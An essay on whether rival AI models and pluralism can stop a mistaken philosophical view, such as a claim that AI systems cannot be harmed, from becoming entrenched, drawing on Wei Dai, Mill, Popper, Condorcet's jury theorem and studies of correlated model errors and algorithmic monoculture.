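# Whether competing AI models and pluralism prevent entrenched philosophical error

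## What does the argument claim, and what is an entrenched philosophical error?

People take moral and philosophical questions to AI systems, including people who write laws or run companies. Several writers on AI safety fear that a wrong answer could spread this way, become widely accepted and then be very hard to undo. A common reply is that pluralism, the lasting presence of several independent sources of judgment, human or artificial, will keep any one answer from becoming permanent. The reasons given are that rival developers build rival models, anyone with the hardware can download and alter some of them, the models disagree with one another, and people are stubborn.

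Suppose most AI advisers gradually come to say that AI systems can't be harmed, now or in the future, because there is nobody there to harm. A legislator drafting a bill on digital minds asks an adviser, gets this answer and leaves out the protections. Courts apply the statute, companies design products around it, and children grow up treating the machines as tools. Later models are trained on what all these people write. Suppose also that the answer is wrong, and that a great many AI systems now have lives that can go well or badly. (The opposite mistake is also possible. People might give up a lot for machines that feel nothing.) Would competition between AI developers have prevented this, or at least kept it reversible?

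The step from advice to laws and habits matters as much as the advice. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) models this step as a loop in which institutions shape users, users shape AI systems and AI systems shape institutions. Change slows as the effects compound, and the paper suggests that this may be harder for a society to escape than a fixed opinion is for one person. It draws on Brian Arthur, who showed how early accidents can fix the later course of a system, and Douglass North, who argued that inefficient institutions persist because of the cost of changing them. The slowdown is a result from a model, and nobody has yet observed it in a law on machine welfare.

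### Error, deference and entrenchment

A philosophical error is a mistaken answer to a question that observation and proof do not settle, such as who can suffer harm or what others owe them. Two engineers might agree on every fact about how a system works and still disagree about whether it can be wronged.

Calling a philosophical view an error assumes that there is something to be wrong about. Readers who doubt this for ethics can take "error" to mean an answer that people would give up after fuller reflection. The fear of entrenchment makes sense on either reading. In a September 2026 interview for the research group Forethought, the blogger Matthew Adelstein leaned towards asking AIs to do what is objectively good rather than what humans would want on reflection, and expected the two to converge in the end.

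Deference means accepting a conclusion because an AI system gives it, without judging the reasons oneself. Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for work in cryptography who has written for years about AI and philosophy, describes how even careful people might come to defer. A philosophical question leads to a tree of arguments, counterarguments and further replies that grows exponentially. AIs could fill in far more of it than any human could read in the time available, so many people will want the AIs to just supply the conclusion. Others would choose deference as a policy. Adelstein thinks that handing high-stakes decisions to AI is the most likely route to a great future, and part of the interview was about whether humans should keep the power to take back control.

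A mistaken conclusion is entrenched when it guides decisions and people have become unlikely to revise it. Both conditions are necessary. A mistake held only by a few eccentrics is not entrenched, even if they will never abandon it, because it does not guide decisions. Nor is a mistaken policy that the next government will probably drop. Entrenchment does not require unanimity. If a mistaken law on AI systems governed what people did and was unlikely to be repealed, the error would be entrenched even if a third of voters thought the law monstrous. If unanimity were required, a single dissenter would be enough to prevent entrenchment, so pluralism would prevent it by definition.

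Lock-in is the extreme case, and here the answer depends on the definition. *What is lock-in*, a survey of rival definitions, includes one from Jess Riedel that ties lock-in to a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. If the singleton's values are stable, they are locked in. This definition would make the pluralist right about lock-in by definition, because a world with several independent powers could not be locked in.

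A later definition, which Riedel wrote with Lukas Finnveden and Carl Shulman in *AGI and Lock-in*, leaves the matter open. William MacAskill quotes it in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) and calls it the best available. Global value lock-in happens at a given time if two things are true:

- Before that time, powerful actors might end up adopting any of many different values.
- After it, all powerful actors hold values from a much smaller subset of those possibilities, and it is very unlikely that any of them will adopt values from outside that subset.

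The definition refers to actors in the plural, so ten governments and five AI companies could compete fiercely and still satisfy it if the range of values among them had narrowed and would not widen again. MacAskill admits that there is no sharp line between lock-in and ordinary dependence on the past, because nobody can say exactly how much narrowing counts. He also rejects the simpler definition of a locked-in society as one that cannot leave its present state, because it would exclude a society whose rulers could change course at any time but never do.

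By these definitions, the law on AI systems could be entrenched for fifty years and then be overturned, without ever having been locked in. Lock-in could also preserve good values as well as bad ones, whereas entrenchment, as used here, always concerns a mistake.

### Why philosophical mistakes might be harder to recover from

Dai worries mainly about recovering from philosophical error. Dai's post *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* (2024) compares AI philosophy with the deformed hands that image generators drew at the time. Developers could solve that problem because anyone can spot a sixth finger, which gave them quick feedback, and because they could photograph more hands if they needed more examples. Dai argued that good training data for philosophy is scarce and that nobody can produce more of it quickly. People also don't agree on what good philosophical reasoning consists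 of, and it is hard to tell whether a system is getting better at it.

A commenter asked why this was any worse than an AI proposing economic policies that look good but are bad. Dai replied that a society can probably recover from bad economic policies. Price controls, for example, can cause queues and shortages that people notice even if they don't care about economic theory. The law in the example might cause no such visible harm. Business would run smoothly, and if a machine complained, the accepted philosophy would already explain why the complaint meant nothing. Dai added that people might also entrench a mistake on purpose, because once technology lets them lock in their present values, many may do so to show loyalty to a religion or an ideology.

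The same commenter objected that people would notice if their AIs were bad at philosophy and would not willingly give them power, just as nobody would employ an AI mathematician known to be bad at mathematics. But a referee can check a mathematical proof line by line, and the dispute is over whether philosophy has a comparable way to check arguments.

The commenter granted that evaluation might be the real difficulty but doubted that philosophy was special in this. Dai was uncertain about much of this but added that uncertainty leaves a lot of room for risk. That seems a fair assessment, because the argument gives a reason to expect slow correction but does not prove that correction will fail.

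### How developers shape a model's answers

The pluralist reply depends on differences between models, which can arise at several points. In pretraining, the first stage, a model learns from a large amount of text, mostly by predicting what comes next. In post-training, which covers the later stages, the developer shapes how the model answers, for instance by rewarding some replies over others.

A model specification, also called a constitution, is a developer's written account of how its models should behave. Developers use it in post-training to shape that behavior. According to Lawfare, a publication on law and security, only Anthropic and OpenAI publish stand-alone documents of this kind. An open-weight model is one whose parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) others can download, run and alter.

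The claim that nobody can harm an AI system might come from the pretraining text, or a developer might train it in afterwards. Someone with an open-weight model could try to train the claim out.

### The four premises

Dai sketched an early form of the pluralist hope in *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* (2019). In this scenario, AIs serve their users, some users care about getting philosophy right, and their AIs protect them and their share of resources until someone works out the answers. A commenter reviewing the post for a newsletter was most optimistic about this route. Dai doubted it, partly because providers competing for customers must offer AIs that give users what they ask for, so the users must also be careful about philosophy. If the AIs answer to their makers instead, the makers hold enormous power, which could corrupt them.

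More recent advocates want plurality by design. *A Thousand AI Constitutions* proposes that each leading developer build many kinds of AI on many constitutions, and lists avoiding value lock-in among the benefits. Naam, in *Two AI Futures to Choose From*, prefers a "Plural" world to a "Singleton" one because concentrated power lay behind some of the worst catastrophes of the last century. This argument is about tyranny, and it could be entirely right even if all the free, competing systems made the same philosophical mistake.

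As a defence against entrenched error, the argument needs four premises:

1. Different systems or people endorse different conclusions.
2. The alternatives reach those who decide.
3. People notice the disagreement, and it leads to correction or at least keeps the question open.
4. This plural state lasts.

The argument needs all four premises to be true of the same question. If each had an 80 per cent chance of being true, independently of the others, all four would be true only about 41 per cent of the time. The premises are surely not independent, but the calculation shows why a general impression that "there are lots of models" gives the argument little support.

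The premise that conclusions differ requires different conclusions on the question at hand. Ten models with ten different manners count as one voice if they all say that nobody can harm an AI, so measurements showing that rival models agree far more than chance or the evidence would explain would count against the premise. Models could also disagree while sharing a presupposition. *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* (2026) argues that many outputs, many users and many recorded preferences can still leave one way of dividing up the world dominant. Advisers might argue over who owns an AI system and who pays when it breaks, while every answer treats the system as property, and counting the answers would not expose that presupposition. Even if all the models agree, human dissent can still make the premise true, as long as the dissenters are independent of the models.

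Alternative views can exist without reaching the legislator. Nearly everyone in government might use the same assistant, while the dissenting view survives in an open-weight model that a few hobbyists run. Judging whether this happens requires evidence of what people consult, not a count of the models on the market. Dai also raises the possibility that AIs could give very different answers to different people, and wonders what Grok, the model from Elon Musk's company, tells Musk about philosophy. Each decision-maker might then hear only one answer, even if AIs collectively gave every possible one.

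Then people have to notice the disagreement and do something about it. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) describes how an assistant can hide a conflict of values by mirroring the user's opinion. The paper says that a system with a different view should be able to hold it under pressure, and that users should be able to tell whether it changed its answer for a reason or to please them. In the example, a legislator who already thinks of machines as tools and an activist who thinks the opposite both hear agreement, so neither learns that there is a dispute. People might also see the conflicting answers and simply pick the one they like, which would count against this premise too. Even noticing the disagreement doesn't guarantee progress, since, as Dai points out, philosophers who have read the same literature often reach different conclusions.

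The last premise is that competition and pluralism will last. Mergers, a law imposing one specification on every developer, or a gradual decline in the number of people who form their views without AI could all undermine it. MacAskill names competition between people, companies, countries and ideologies as one of the reasons societies change, and warns that a global concentration of power might end it. The error itself could also weaken pluralism. If the law treats AIs as incapable of being harmed, funding for research into whether they can be may disappear, leaving few people able to reopen the question.

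### The strong claim and the weak claim

People who invoke pluralism may be making a strong claim or a weak one. The strong claim is that with enough independent judges and open argument, the better answer tends to win. The weak claim is that plurality keeps errors open to revision, whether or not anyone ever finds the right answer.

Singer and Garzino Demo (2026), in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, come close to the strong claim for science. They draw on formal results and research into organisations to argue that deep breakthroughs will come more from groups of AI agents that think differently from one another than from a single superintelligent agent. But experiments can expose a bad scientific theory. Applying the argument to whether anyone can harm an AI requires a substitute for experiments, which Dai says philosophy lacks.

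The weak claim requires only a real chance that the error will be revised. Fifty years on, the law may still be wrong, but a party campaigns against it, some advisers argue the other side, and a court would hear the case. A legal power to repeal the law would not be enough on its own, for the same reason MacAskill gives about rulers who could change course but never do. Even if the weak claim is true, that would not help any systems that suffered during those fifty years, and a society that can revise its errors can also revise its true beliefs.

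The two claims need different evidence. Experiments in which disagreeing groups move towards correct answers support the strong claim, while a finding that people keep disagreeing supports at most the weak one. In a June 2026 Forethought interview, Dai discussed the closely related question of whether a good future needs philosophical convergence or whether institutional design is enough. A defender of the weak claim can accept that institutional design is enough. Dai says in the forum comments that people would need something harder, an account of how to reason about values that is convincing enough for everyone to accept.

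"Pluralism" can also mean value pluralism, the view that there are many real goods and that they often cannot be reconciled. R Street's *AI Safety Requires Pluralism, Not a Single Moral Operating System* invokes the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held this view. Value pluralism concerns what is good, while pluralism in the present argument concerns how many independent judges there are. Either can exist without the other, since a thousand independent advisers might all believe that only pleasure matters, and a single dominant adviser might teach everyone Berlin's view.

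## Why expect rivalry and dissent to correct mistakes?

The best-known argument that open disagreement removes mistakes is in the second chapter of John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Mill argues that a silenced opinion may be true, and that whoever suppresses it assumes they cannot be wrong. Or it may be mostly false but contain part of the truth that the accepted view lacks. Even if the accepted view is entirely true, people who never have to defend it will hold it as a prejudice, without knowing the grounds for it. In time they will forget what it means, and it will stop affecting how they live.

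Mill also argues that people can correct their mistakes through discussion and experience. He insists that experience alone is not enough, because somebody has to argue about how to interpret it. He expected debate to persuade calmer bystanders, who hear both sides and have less at stake, rather than people already committed to a side. In the example of the law on digital minds, the advocates of machine welfare would need to persuade a few undecided members of a committee, not the companies that sell the machines.

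Mill meant this for questions whose answers can't be proved. In mathematics, he says, all the argument is on one side, while in morals, religion and politics people have to weigh reasons on both sides. Dissent can correct mistakes on such questions only if bystanders respond to better reasons at least somewhat more often than to worse ones. If a bad answer causes no visible harm, as Dai fears, they could drift steadily towards whichever side has the more likeable advocates.

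Mill adds that people should hear the opposing case from those who believe it and defend it in earnest, not only from their own teachers, who present it together with their refutations. An AI assistant that lists considerations on both sides is in much the same position as the teacher. It may present the opposing case better than most teachers did, but anyone relying on Mill's argument should want some AI advisers or people who argue for the rejected view as hard as a believer would.

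Mill called it a pleasant falsehood that truth always triumphs over persecution, and thought history was full of cases where persecutors had succeeded. He thought the advantage of a true opinion is that people tend to rediscover it over the ages, until it reappears at a time when it can survive. This process is slow and requires each generation to contain people who work out opinions for themselves. Mill also expected the number of undisputed doctrines to grow as humanity improved. He thought this was good where the doctrines were true and dangerous where they were false, but people living through it would have trouble telling which was happening.

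### Criticism, and governments that voters can remove

Karl Popper, the twentieth-century philosopher of science, argued that knowledge grows when people make guesses and then they and their rivals try to show that those guesses are wrong. He thought that scientists could be as partisan as anyone else, and that science is objective because they check one another in public. This supports the case for pluralism, because it implies that partisan advisers could correct errors without an unusually wise or neutral judge, provided they criticised one another's answers.

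Mistakes are harder to correct in philosophy than in science, where experiments can expose them. In *Conjectures and Refutations* (1963), Popper said that no observation could refute determinism or idealism, but he thought both were false and that people could criticise them rationally. A philosophical theory tries to solve some problem, so a critic can ask whether it solves that problem, whether a rival theory solves it better, and whether it has only moved the difficulty somewhere else.

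Someone who says that people can harm a crab but not an AI system should be able to explain the difference. If the answer is that the crab is made of living cells, a critic can ask why cells matter. Such questions can seriously challenge a view without any experiment. But people can make their views consistent either by protecting AI systems or by ceasing to care about crabs. Criticism corrects the error only if they hold their other convictions firmly enough to give up the mistaken one instead.

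In politics, Popper wanted to ask how to get rid of bad rulers without bloodshed, rather than who should rule. Goldstein and Salib (2026) build on this in *Liberalism Forever* to defend markets and democracy as the best institutions for the far future. Voters may know too little to pick the best policy, but they only have to notice that things are going badly and vote the government out. Goldstein and Salib think this argument will become stronger, because the growing range of possible futures makes it harder to choose the right policy in advance, and because a long-lived dictator could keep a bad policy in place for longer than any past ruler.

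Their historical case is Marx, who identified real dangers in early industrial capitalism but wrongly concluded that only a radical transition could address them. Liberal societies instead produced the welfare state, whose details nobody could have predicted. This is a good example of institutions solving a problem without an agreed philosophy of labour. But workers knew they were poor, and once they had the vote, they could use it to press for change. If the law on digital minds were wrong, most voters would not notice, and the digital minds would have no vote.

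In a 2026 interview with Forethought, Goldstein and Salib favoured giving the vote to AIs that have their own values. This would address the second difficulty, because the possible victims would have a way to complain. However, a society that wrongly regards machines as tools would have no moral reason to let them vote until it had corrected that mistake, although it might do so to keep the peace with powerful systems.

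Elections can correct an error about beings who cannot vote if dissenters first change enough voters' minds, which depends on the kind of discussion Mill describes. For example, the British Parliament passed a law against cruelty to cattle in 1822 because humans argued for it. In the same interview, however, Goldstein and Salib expected the arguments for democracy as a source of good judgment to weaken once AI matches human abilities, which is awkward for the strong claim. They put more trust in the arguments about leaders' incentives and about making political promises credible.

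### Profiting from a rival's mistake

Commercial rivalry gives people a reason to look for errors even if they don't care about truth. Goldstein and Salib point out that markets for stocks, commodities and insurance reward whoever produces new information that shifts the consensus. A trader who discovers that a company has faked its accounts can bet against the shares, publish the evidence and profit. Nobody has to appoint the trader or approve the investigation. An AI developer could similarly gain by showing that a competitor's model gives bad advice, and it would have the staff and money to find mistakes that an unpaid critic might miss.

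The trader makes money because the truth about the accounts eventually comes out. The truth about whether a machine can suffer does not come out in this way, so nobody can settle a bet on it. Economists call a product a "credence good" if buyers cannot judge its quality even after using it, as with some car repairs. Moral advice is close to an extreme case. A developer that accused its rival of a philosophical mistake would have to convince customers who had no independent way to check and might prefer the rival's answer anyway. The profit motive should work much better on the parts of a dispute that can be checked. For example, a developer could profit from showing that a competitor's model had misreported the research on machine consciousness, which would sometimes also weaken the model's conclusion.

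A company can also make money from people whom a competitor offends, without proving the competitor wrong. R Street describes two religious products that do something like this. Magisterium AI was trained on papal encyclicals and Catholic doctrine, while Rebbe.io, a Jewish assistant, draws only on rabbinic sources and reasoning about religious law. If the largest developers all gave the same secular answer to a moral question, products like these could keep other answers available.

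This supports the weak claim, that errors stay open to revision, more than the strong one. Members of a community may be least likely to hear that it is wrong from its own assistant. Magisterium AI, for example, declines to speculate even on questions that divide the Church. The mechanism also depends on offended people having money to spend, and in the machine case the wronged parties are not customers. A company could sell their human sympathisers an assistant that takes machine welfare seriously, but a legislator who was never offended by the usual answer would have no reason to buy it.

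### Many AI systems checking one another

Hector Zenil and colleagues argue mathematically that a system powerful enough for general intelligence will inevitably explore behaviour nobody planned for, so no developer can guarantee perfect alignment. Their PNAS Nexus paper, summarised in King's College London's *Researchers argue for diversity over control in AI development* (2026), instead proposes "agentic neurodivergence", an ecosystem of AI agents with different goals and values, each partly aligned with some human values. The agents would compete and cooperate without any one dominating, and if one became harmful, the others would counterbalance it.

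To test this, the researchers prompted AI systems to play different roles. Some prioritized human welfare, some prioritized the environment, and some had no particular values. The researchers then asked ethically provocative questions and tried to push the systems towards extreme positions. Commercial models such as GPT-4 and Claude were hard to push into harmful positions, but the same rigidity made them harder to correct if they were already wrong. Open-source models were easier to influence and produced a wider range of views, which the researchers thought made the group more resilient and less likely to converge on a single harmful opinion.

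Training a model to resist manipulation may also make it resist good arguments, which could entrench its errors. But a model that is easy to influence will move towards bad answers as readily as good ones, unless something makes the better arguments more influential. A wide spread of opinions is not evidence that the group is moving towards better answers. The experiment also concerned extreme positions, which other agents may recognise as extreme. An entrenched philosophical error would probably sound like moderate common sense, as "A machine is only a tool" does.

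R Street's essay compares diversity among AI systems to firebreaks. If all AI systems share the same assumptions, one flaw could spread through billions of them, while systems with different designs, values and professional duties would contain it. The essay also proposes that AI systems acquire "metis", a term it borrows from the political anthropologist James C. Scott for practical wisdom that comes from experience. They would do so by facing conflicts between their rules and having to justify their choices to people and systems that disagree. Delphi, a system that the Allen Institute for AI released in 2021, shows the kind of failure this is meant to avoid. It had learned from millions of crowd-sourced moral judgments, but it rejected lying to protect a friend and then reversed itself when the question specified that the liar was a woman.

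Critics could catch Delphi's mistake because the two answers were inconsistent, and contact with many critics would probably make systems better at avoiding inconsistency. It is less clear that such contact would help with a consistent mistake that the critics share. Diversity can also stop a mistake from spreading only if the differences are relevant to it, and differences in professional duty or religion may have no bearing on the moral status of machines.

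The essay starts from Isaiah Berlin's value pluralism, which gives a reason to distrust any single moral code, since ranking all goods in one order will sometimes sacrifice a real good with no acknowledgment of the loss. In the essay's example, medical ethics requires a doctor to confess an error, while a lawyer must advise the same doctor to keep quiet, and neither code is wrong. Disagreement between advisers is valuable here even if it never ends. But when the disagreement is about whether there is anyone inside a machine to harm, one of the answers is mistaken rather than two goods being in conflict, and giving each answer its own sphere would leave the mistake in place.

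### Robust institutions or careful philosophy

One version of the pluralist reply depends on neither AI advisers nor markets. In an online exchange with Wei Dai, a critic argued that people who want to prevent lock-in should do roughly what classical liberals have always done: oppose expansionist powers such as the Nazis, uphold democracy at home, protect free speech and leave their descendants more options through economic growth. Nobody can trace all the effects of their actions on other intelligent people, the critic said, so it is often wise to follow rules that seem robustly good without knowing exactly why they work. The critic considered careful philosophy riskier, because intellectual elites have tended to be the fervent believers in systems such as communism, while many ordinary people took them less seriously. The critic therefore suggested that the world might be better off with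 less philosophy.

Dai granted that a little philosophy can worsen people's thinking before more philosophy improves it, and said this was a reason not to push random people into the subject. But Dai distinguished careful reasoning from the loose thinking that has been called philosophy in most times and places. Dai also asked what makes the liberal rules robust without an explicit principle, such as the value of keeping moral options open, to guide people in adapting them to new circumstances.

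The critic thought that the claim depended heavily on the word "careful", since much academic philosophy is bad and the field attracts people who already hold particular views. The critic also asked for historical examples. Dai listed social Darwinism and revolutions driven by flawed ideologies as harms that better reasoning might have prevented. Dai also credited philosophy with spreading the idea of moral uncertainty among AI researchers, who now rarely propose to build the one true morality into a machine.

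Dai's most detailed example was a short essay that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote under Dai's direction. It argues that Enlightenment thinkers treated rights as natural and self-evident, which led reformers to underestimate the institutions and habits that rights depend on. Chinese revolutionaries then replaced a monarchy with a republic very quickly, and the collapse that followed helped bring the Communists to power. If this is right, democracy, one of the critic's robust rules, failed in China because people had adopted it without understanding why it works. But the revolution had many causes, and this contestable reading of it is weak evidence on its own.

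The critic seems right that free speech and elections have a better record against tyranny than philosophers do. They help less against a mistake that nearly everyone shares. Free speech lets people dissent, but someone first has to work out what is wrong with the shared view. The critic accepted that philosophical reasoning had helped identify the risk of extinction from AI, but suspected that the movement this reasoning inspired had done more harm than good so far.

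In the June 2026 interview on institutional design and convergence, Forethought asked Dai whether leading AIs' wisdom would lag dangerously behind their abilities in coding, mathematics and science. If every developer's models are brilliant at mathematics but poor at philosophy, even good institutions will have only poor philosophical arguments to choose from. The interview also covered how status games distort moral discussion. Dai has argued elsewhere that morality is in large part a status game, and that people avoid saying so because admitting it lowers their status. This is a problem for Mill's mechanism because bystanders who want to be admired may adopt the view that raises their status, however carefully both sides have argued.

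Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* argues that the most likely way to a mostly great future is partial agreement in ethics combined with trade. For example, a minority that cared about digital minds might offer a majority that did not care something in exchange for protecting some of them. This would help those minds but leave the majority as mistaken as before.

### Living together without agreeing on a truth

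In *Societal and technological progress* (2025), Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind but writing in their own names, doubt that convergence is a sensible goal. They reject what they call the Axiom of Rational Convergence, the idea that rational agents with enough time, information and freedom from bias would end up with a single correct set of beliefs and values. They compare it to Euclid's axiom about parallel lines, which geometers can replace to get a different but consistent geometry. They say some moral disagreements do not go away with more education, information or time to think, and that trying to put one correct vision into practice risks coercing everyone who does not fit it.

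Leibo and colleagues take their picture of progress from the philosopher Richard Rorty, who compared it to sewing a large, many-coloured quilt rather than getting a clearer view of something true and deep. They think AI research should progress in the same way. In practice, AI systems would have rich information about the setting they act in, and communities would shape the norms of the systems they use. The systems would keep learning from approval and disapproval, and many overlapping authorities, from users to regulators, would share the decisions. All these systems could still be based on one foundation model, so the diversity that Leibo and colleagues want does not require separately built models.

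This is a strong defence of peaceful coexistence. People accept a judge's unwelcome ruling because they think the procedure is legitimate, and opposing parties pass laws together without sharing values. But it gives weaker support to the claim that mistakes will be corrected. Leibo and colleagues treat morality as a set of practical solutions that humans construct for living together. By that standard, a law on digital minds would be a good solution if it caused no conflict between human communities, however much the machines suffered. Approval and disapproval would not correct the mistake either, because people who regard a machine as a tool do not treat its complaints as disapproval.

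Leibo and colleagues have a partial reply. They distinguish disagreements that better information might resolve from clashes between ways of life, so they can say that a community has its facts wrong. Rorty counted it as progress when people came to notice the pain of those they had ignored. A later society could include machines in the quilt and, by its own standards, judge its ancestors mistaken. If an error is an answer that people would give up after fuller reflection, a community can be in error even if other communities would reach different answers on reflection.

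That is enough for the weak claim, because people can keep changing their minds whether or not there is a truth for them to reach. It does not support the strong claim. A society that stopped protecting machines could also judge its ancestors mistaken by its own standards, and someone who denies that there is a truth about the matter would struggle to explain why one change was a correction and the other a relapse.

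Believing in moral truth does not guarantee correction either. Goldstein and Salib consider people who avoid arguments that might change their values. A visionary who retreats to the desert to escape unwelcome truths may die there without followers, while an evangelist who preaches to anyone who will listen risks being persuaded in return. Isolation is therefore a competitive disadvantage, and over time open exchange should favour moral progress. They add that this holds only if exchange tends towards truth and not merely towards ideas that spread well. Competition also selects values, as the economist Robin Hanson has stressed, and those that win need not be true.

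Goldstein and Salib's argument depends little on moral progress. They argue that markets can raise welfare even when participants are selfish, so a future with locked-in values might still be among the best available. They measure welfare by how well preferences are satisfied, and acknowledge that lock-in would be more worrying if welfare consisted of something else, such as pleasure. Machines that could suffer but couldn't buy or vote would be in a bad position on either view, because markets and elections could work perfectly without reflecting anything the machines felt.

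## How much do extra opinions help when they share causes?

Rivalry can expose mistakes only if the rivals do not all make the same ones. If five AI advisers tell a legislator that nobody can harm a machine, they may have reached that answer separately or all picked it up from the same source. The mathematics of group judgment shows that this difference greatly affects how much evidence their agreement provides.

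### Condorcet's theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published the basic result in 1785. It concerns a group that takes a majority vote between two answers, one of which is correct. The theorem has two conditions:

- Each judge is more likely than not to be right, and all are equally likely to be.
- The judges are right or wrong independently, so learning that one of them made a mistake says nothing about the others.

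If both conditions hold, the majority is more likely to be right the larger the group, and its chance of being right approaches 100 per cent (counting only odd-sized groups, to avoid ties). Similarly, a coin slightly weighted towards heads is more likely to land mostly heads the more times it is tossed. If five independent models are each right 60 per cent of the time, their majority is right about 68 per cent of the time. With 101 such models, the majority is right about 98 per cent of the time.

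The same arithmetic makes the majority less reliable than a single model when each model is wrong more often than right. If each of the five models is right only 40 per cent of the time, the majority is right 32 per cent of the time, and with 101 models only about 2 per cent. So the theorem helps the pluralist only if the models do better than chance on the question at hand. A model could be excellent at most things and still fail this condition on one question. If nearly all the text it learned from treats machines as tools, for example, it may well do worse than chance on whether a machine can be harmed.

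The theorem also assumes that there is a correct answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that this does not require moral facts independent of human beings. A society can construct the standard of correctness, provided the standard is settled before the vote and does not depend on how the group decides. The answer people would reach after fuller reflection could therefore count as correct, unless it would depend on which advisers they happened to consult.

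### Why separate judges can still fail together

Judges who never communicate may still not be independent in Condorcet's sense. A secret ballot stops voters from copying one another, but they may still share evidence, a language, a set of concepts, or even a hot and noisy room. Similarly, two AI developers could share nothing about their work and still produce models with the same mistake, because both models learned from the same books and websites. If one is wrong, the shared material was probably misleading, which makes the other more likely to be wrong too.

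Judges may well be independent once their shared causes are held fixed, but then the competence condition fails. The shared evidence will be misleading in some cases, and in those cases the judges do worse than chance. Dietrich (2008) examined several interpretations of the probabilities in the theorem and found none under which both conditions are justified together.

Suppose the text that every model learns from supports the right answer on 70 per cent of philosophical questions and the wrong one on the rest, and that each model independently follows the text 80 per cent of the time. A single model is then right 62 per cent of the time. Adding models makes the majority more accurate, but the group "cannot beat the facts", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it. Its accuracy never exceeds 70 per cent, because the majority in a large group gives whichever answer the text supports.

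### The chance that everyone is wrong

The strong claim, that the better answer tends to win, depends on something like a correct majority, while the weak claim, that errors stay open to revision, needs only one dissenter. If four advisers say that nobody can harm a machine and the fifth disagrees, the legislator at least has a chance of learning that there is a dispute. If all five wrongly say that nobody can, there is no disagreement to alert the legislator, and their agreement will look like good evidence.

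If a shared cause makes the five models, each right 60 per cent of the time, all give the same answer in half of cases, the majority's accuracy falls only slightly, from 68 per cent to 64 per cent. But the chance that all five are wrong rises from 1 per cent to about 21 per cent. Nearly all of this comes from the half of cases with the shared cause, where the common answer is wrong 40 per cent of the time.

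Adding more models would not help much. With the shared cause, even a thousand models would all be wrong in 20 per cent of cases, because in half of all cases they would all give the same answer. Ten independent models would all be wrong in about one case in 10,000.

Some models can still dissent, though, if the shared cause influences their answers without determining them. In the example of the misleading text, each model had a 20 per cent chance of going against the text, so about ten out of fifty models would give the right answer even when the text was wrong. They would be outvoted, but their view would survive. If the shared cause were a presupposition that no model ever questioned, there would be no dissenting minority.

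Which advisers are worth adding can also depend on which of the two claims is being considered. Adding an adviser who is less competent than the existing ones can make a majority less reliable. But an independent adviser who is right only 40 per cent of the time still cuts the chance that everyone is wrong by 40 per cent, so such an adviser may be well worth having for the weak claim. Two advisers' errors could even be negatively correlated. Two models that are each wrong 40 per cent of the time could in principle never be wrong together, if each were right wherever the other failed. Nobody could arrange this exactly without already knowing where the errors were.

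### The effective number of opinions

Statisticians express the cost of correlation as an effective number of opinions, meaning how many fully independent opinions a group of correlated ones is worth. For *n* opinions it is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the average correlation between the errors of two members. It is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always make mistakes together. The formula comes from the behaviour of averages. Averaging *n* independent opinions of equal quality divides the random variation in the result by *n*. Correlation multiplies what is left by 1 + (n − 1)ρ, so the group does only as much as a smaller independent group would.

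Ten models with a correlation of 0.6 are worth 10/6.4, or about 1.6 independent opinions. A thousand would be worth only about 1.7, because the effective number cannot exceed 1 divided by the correlation. A correlation of 0.6 is realistic. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports correlations of 0.56 and 0.60 on two tests of leading models from three developers.

Hossain and colleagues warn that the effective number does not predict how accurate a majority vote will be, and that the pattern of the shared errors matters as well as their amount. The table shows why, using the example of five advisers who are each right 60 per cent of the time.

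| How the five advisers are related | Effective number | Majority right | All five wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully independent | 5 | 68% | 1% |
| All answer as one in half of cases | 1.7 | 64% | 21% |
| All answer as one in 30% of cases | 2.3 | 66% | 13% |
| Three are copies of one model, two are independent | 2.3 | 60% | 6% |

The last two groups have the same effective number. The group with three copies has the least accurate majority vote, because the copies can outvote everyone else. Yet it is only half as likely as the other group to have no member with the right answer. A market with one dominant model and two separate small ones could therefore be poor at finding the right answer by majority vote but still fairly good at preserving dissent. An average correlation would not show this, so anyone assessing the weak claim should also check how often every model fails on the same question.

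### Many algorithms, or one that combines them

In a monoculture, many decisions rest on one system or on systems that behave alike. Concern about this draws on an analogy with farming, where one disease can destroy a whole field of identical plants. Kleinberg and Raghavan's *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) showed that a shared algorithm can do harm even without such a shock. In their model, two firms hire one person each from the same pool. They choose in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate left. Each firm can use its own evaluator or an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking.

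If both firms use the algorithm, the firm that chooses second has to take the next name on the same list, which has the same mistakes. Its own evaluator would rank the remaining candidates separately. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under two assumptions, there is always some algorithm more accurate than the firms' own evaluators that each firm does best to adopt, whatever the other does, even though the two firms would hire better people overall if both kept their own evaluators. First, when two equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the top name on either list must on average be better than the second name on that list. Second, it must be better to choose after a less accurate rival, who is more likely to leave a good candidate behind.

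Legislatures could end up in a similar position if each sensibly chose the most reliable adviser on the market. Together they might know less than if each had used a different, slightly less reliable one.

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, find much of the wider case against monoculture weak. The best-known complaint is that a shared algorithm shuts the same people out of work everywhere. They reply that with a fixed number of jobs, the number of people left without one is the same however many algorithms there are. They take two objections about information more seriously.

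Many algorithms together provide more information than a single algorithm of the same quality. In simulations of hiring, 1,000 candidates each had a true value, which firms estimated with some random error. Firms whose estimates had separate errors hired better people than firms that all relied on one shared estimate. A single algorithm that averaged all the separate estimates, called an ensemble, did better still, because it could use everyone's information in every decision, while a separate firm used only its own.

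The other objection is about exploration. Hedden and Raghavan imagine people who arrive one after another and choose between two options with unknown success rates. Each person picks whichever option has the better record so far. If the better option does badly early on by chance, people stop choosing it, so its record cannot recover. Let *W* be the chance that a group settles for good on the worse option. If *k* groups learn separately, the chance that they all settle on it is *W* to the power *k*. With *W* at 20 per cent, five groups would all go wrong in about 3 cases out of 10,000.

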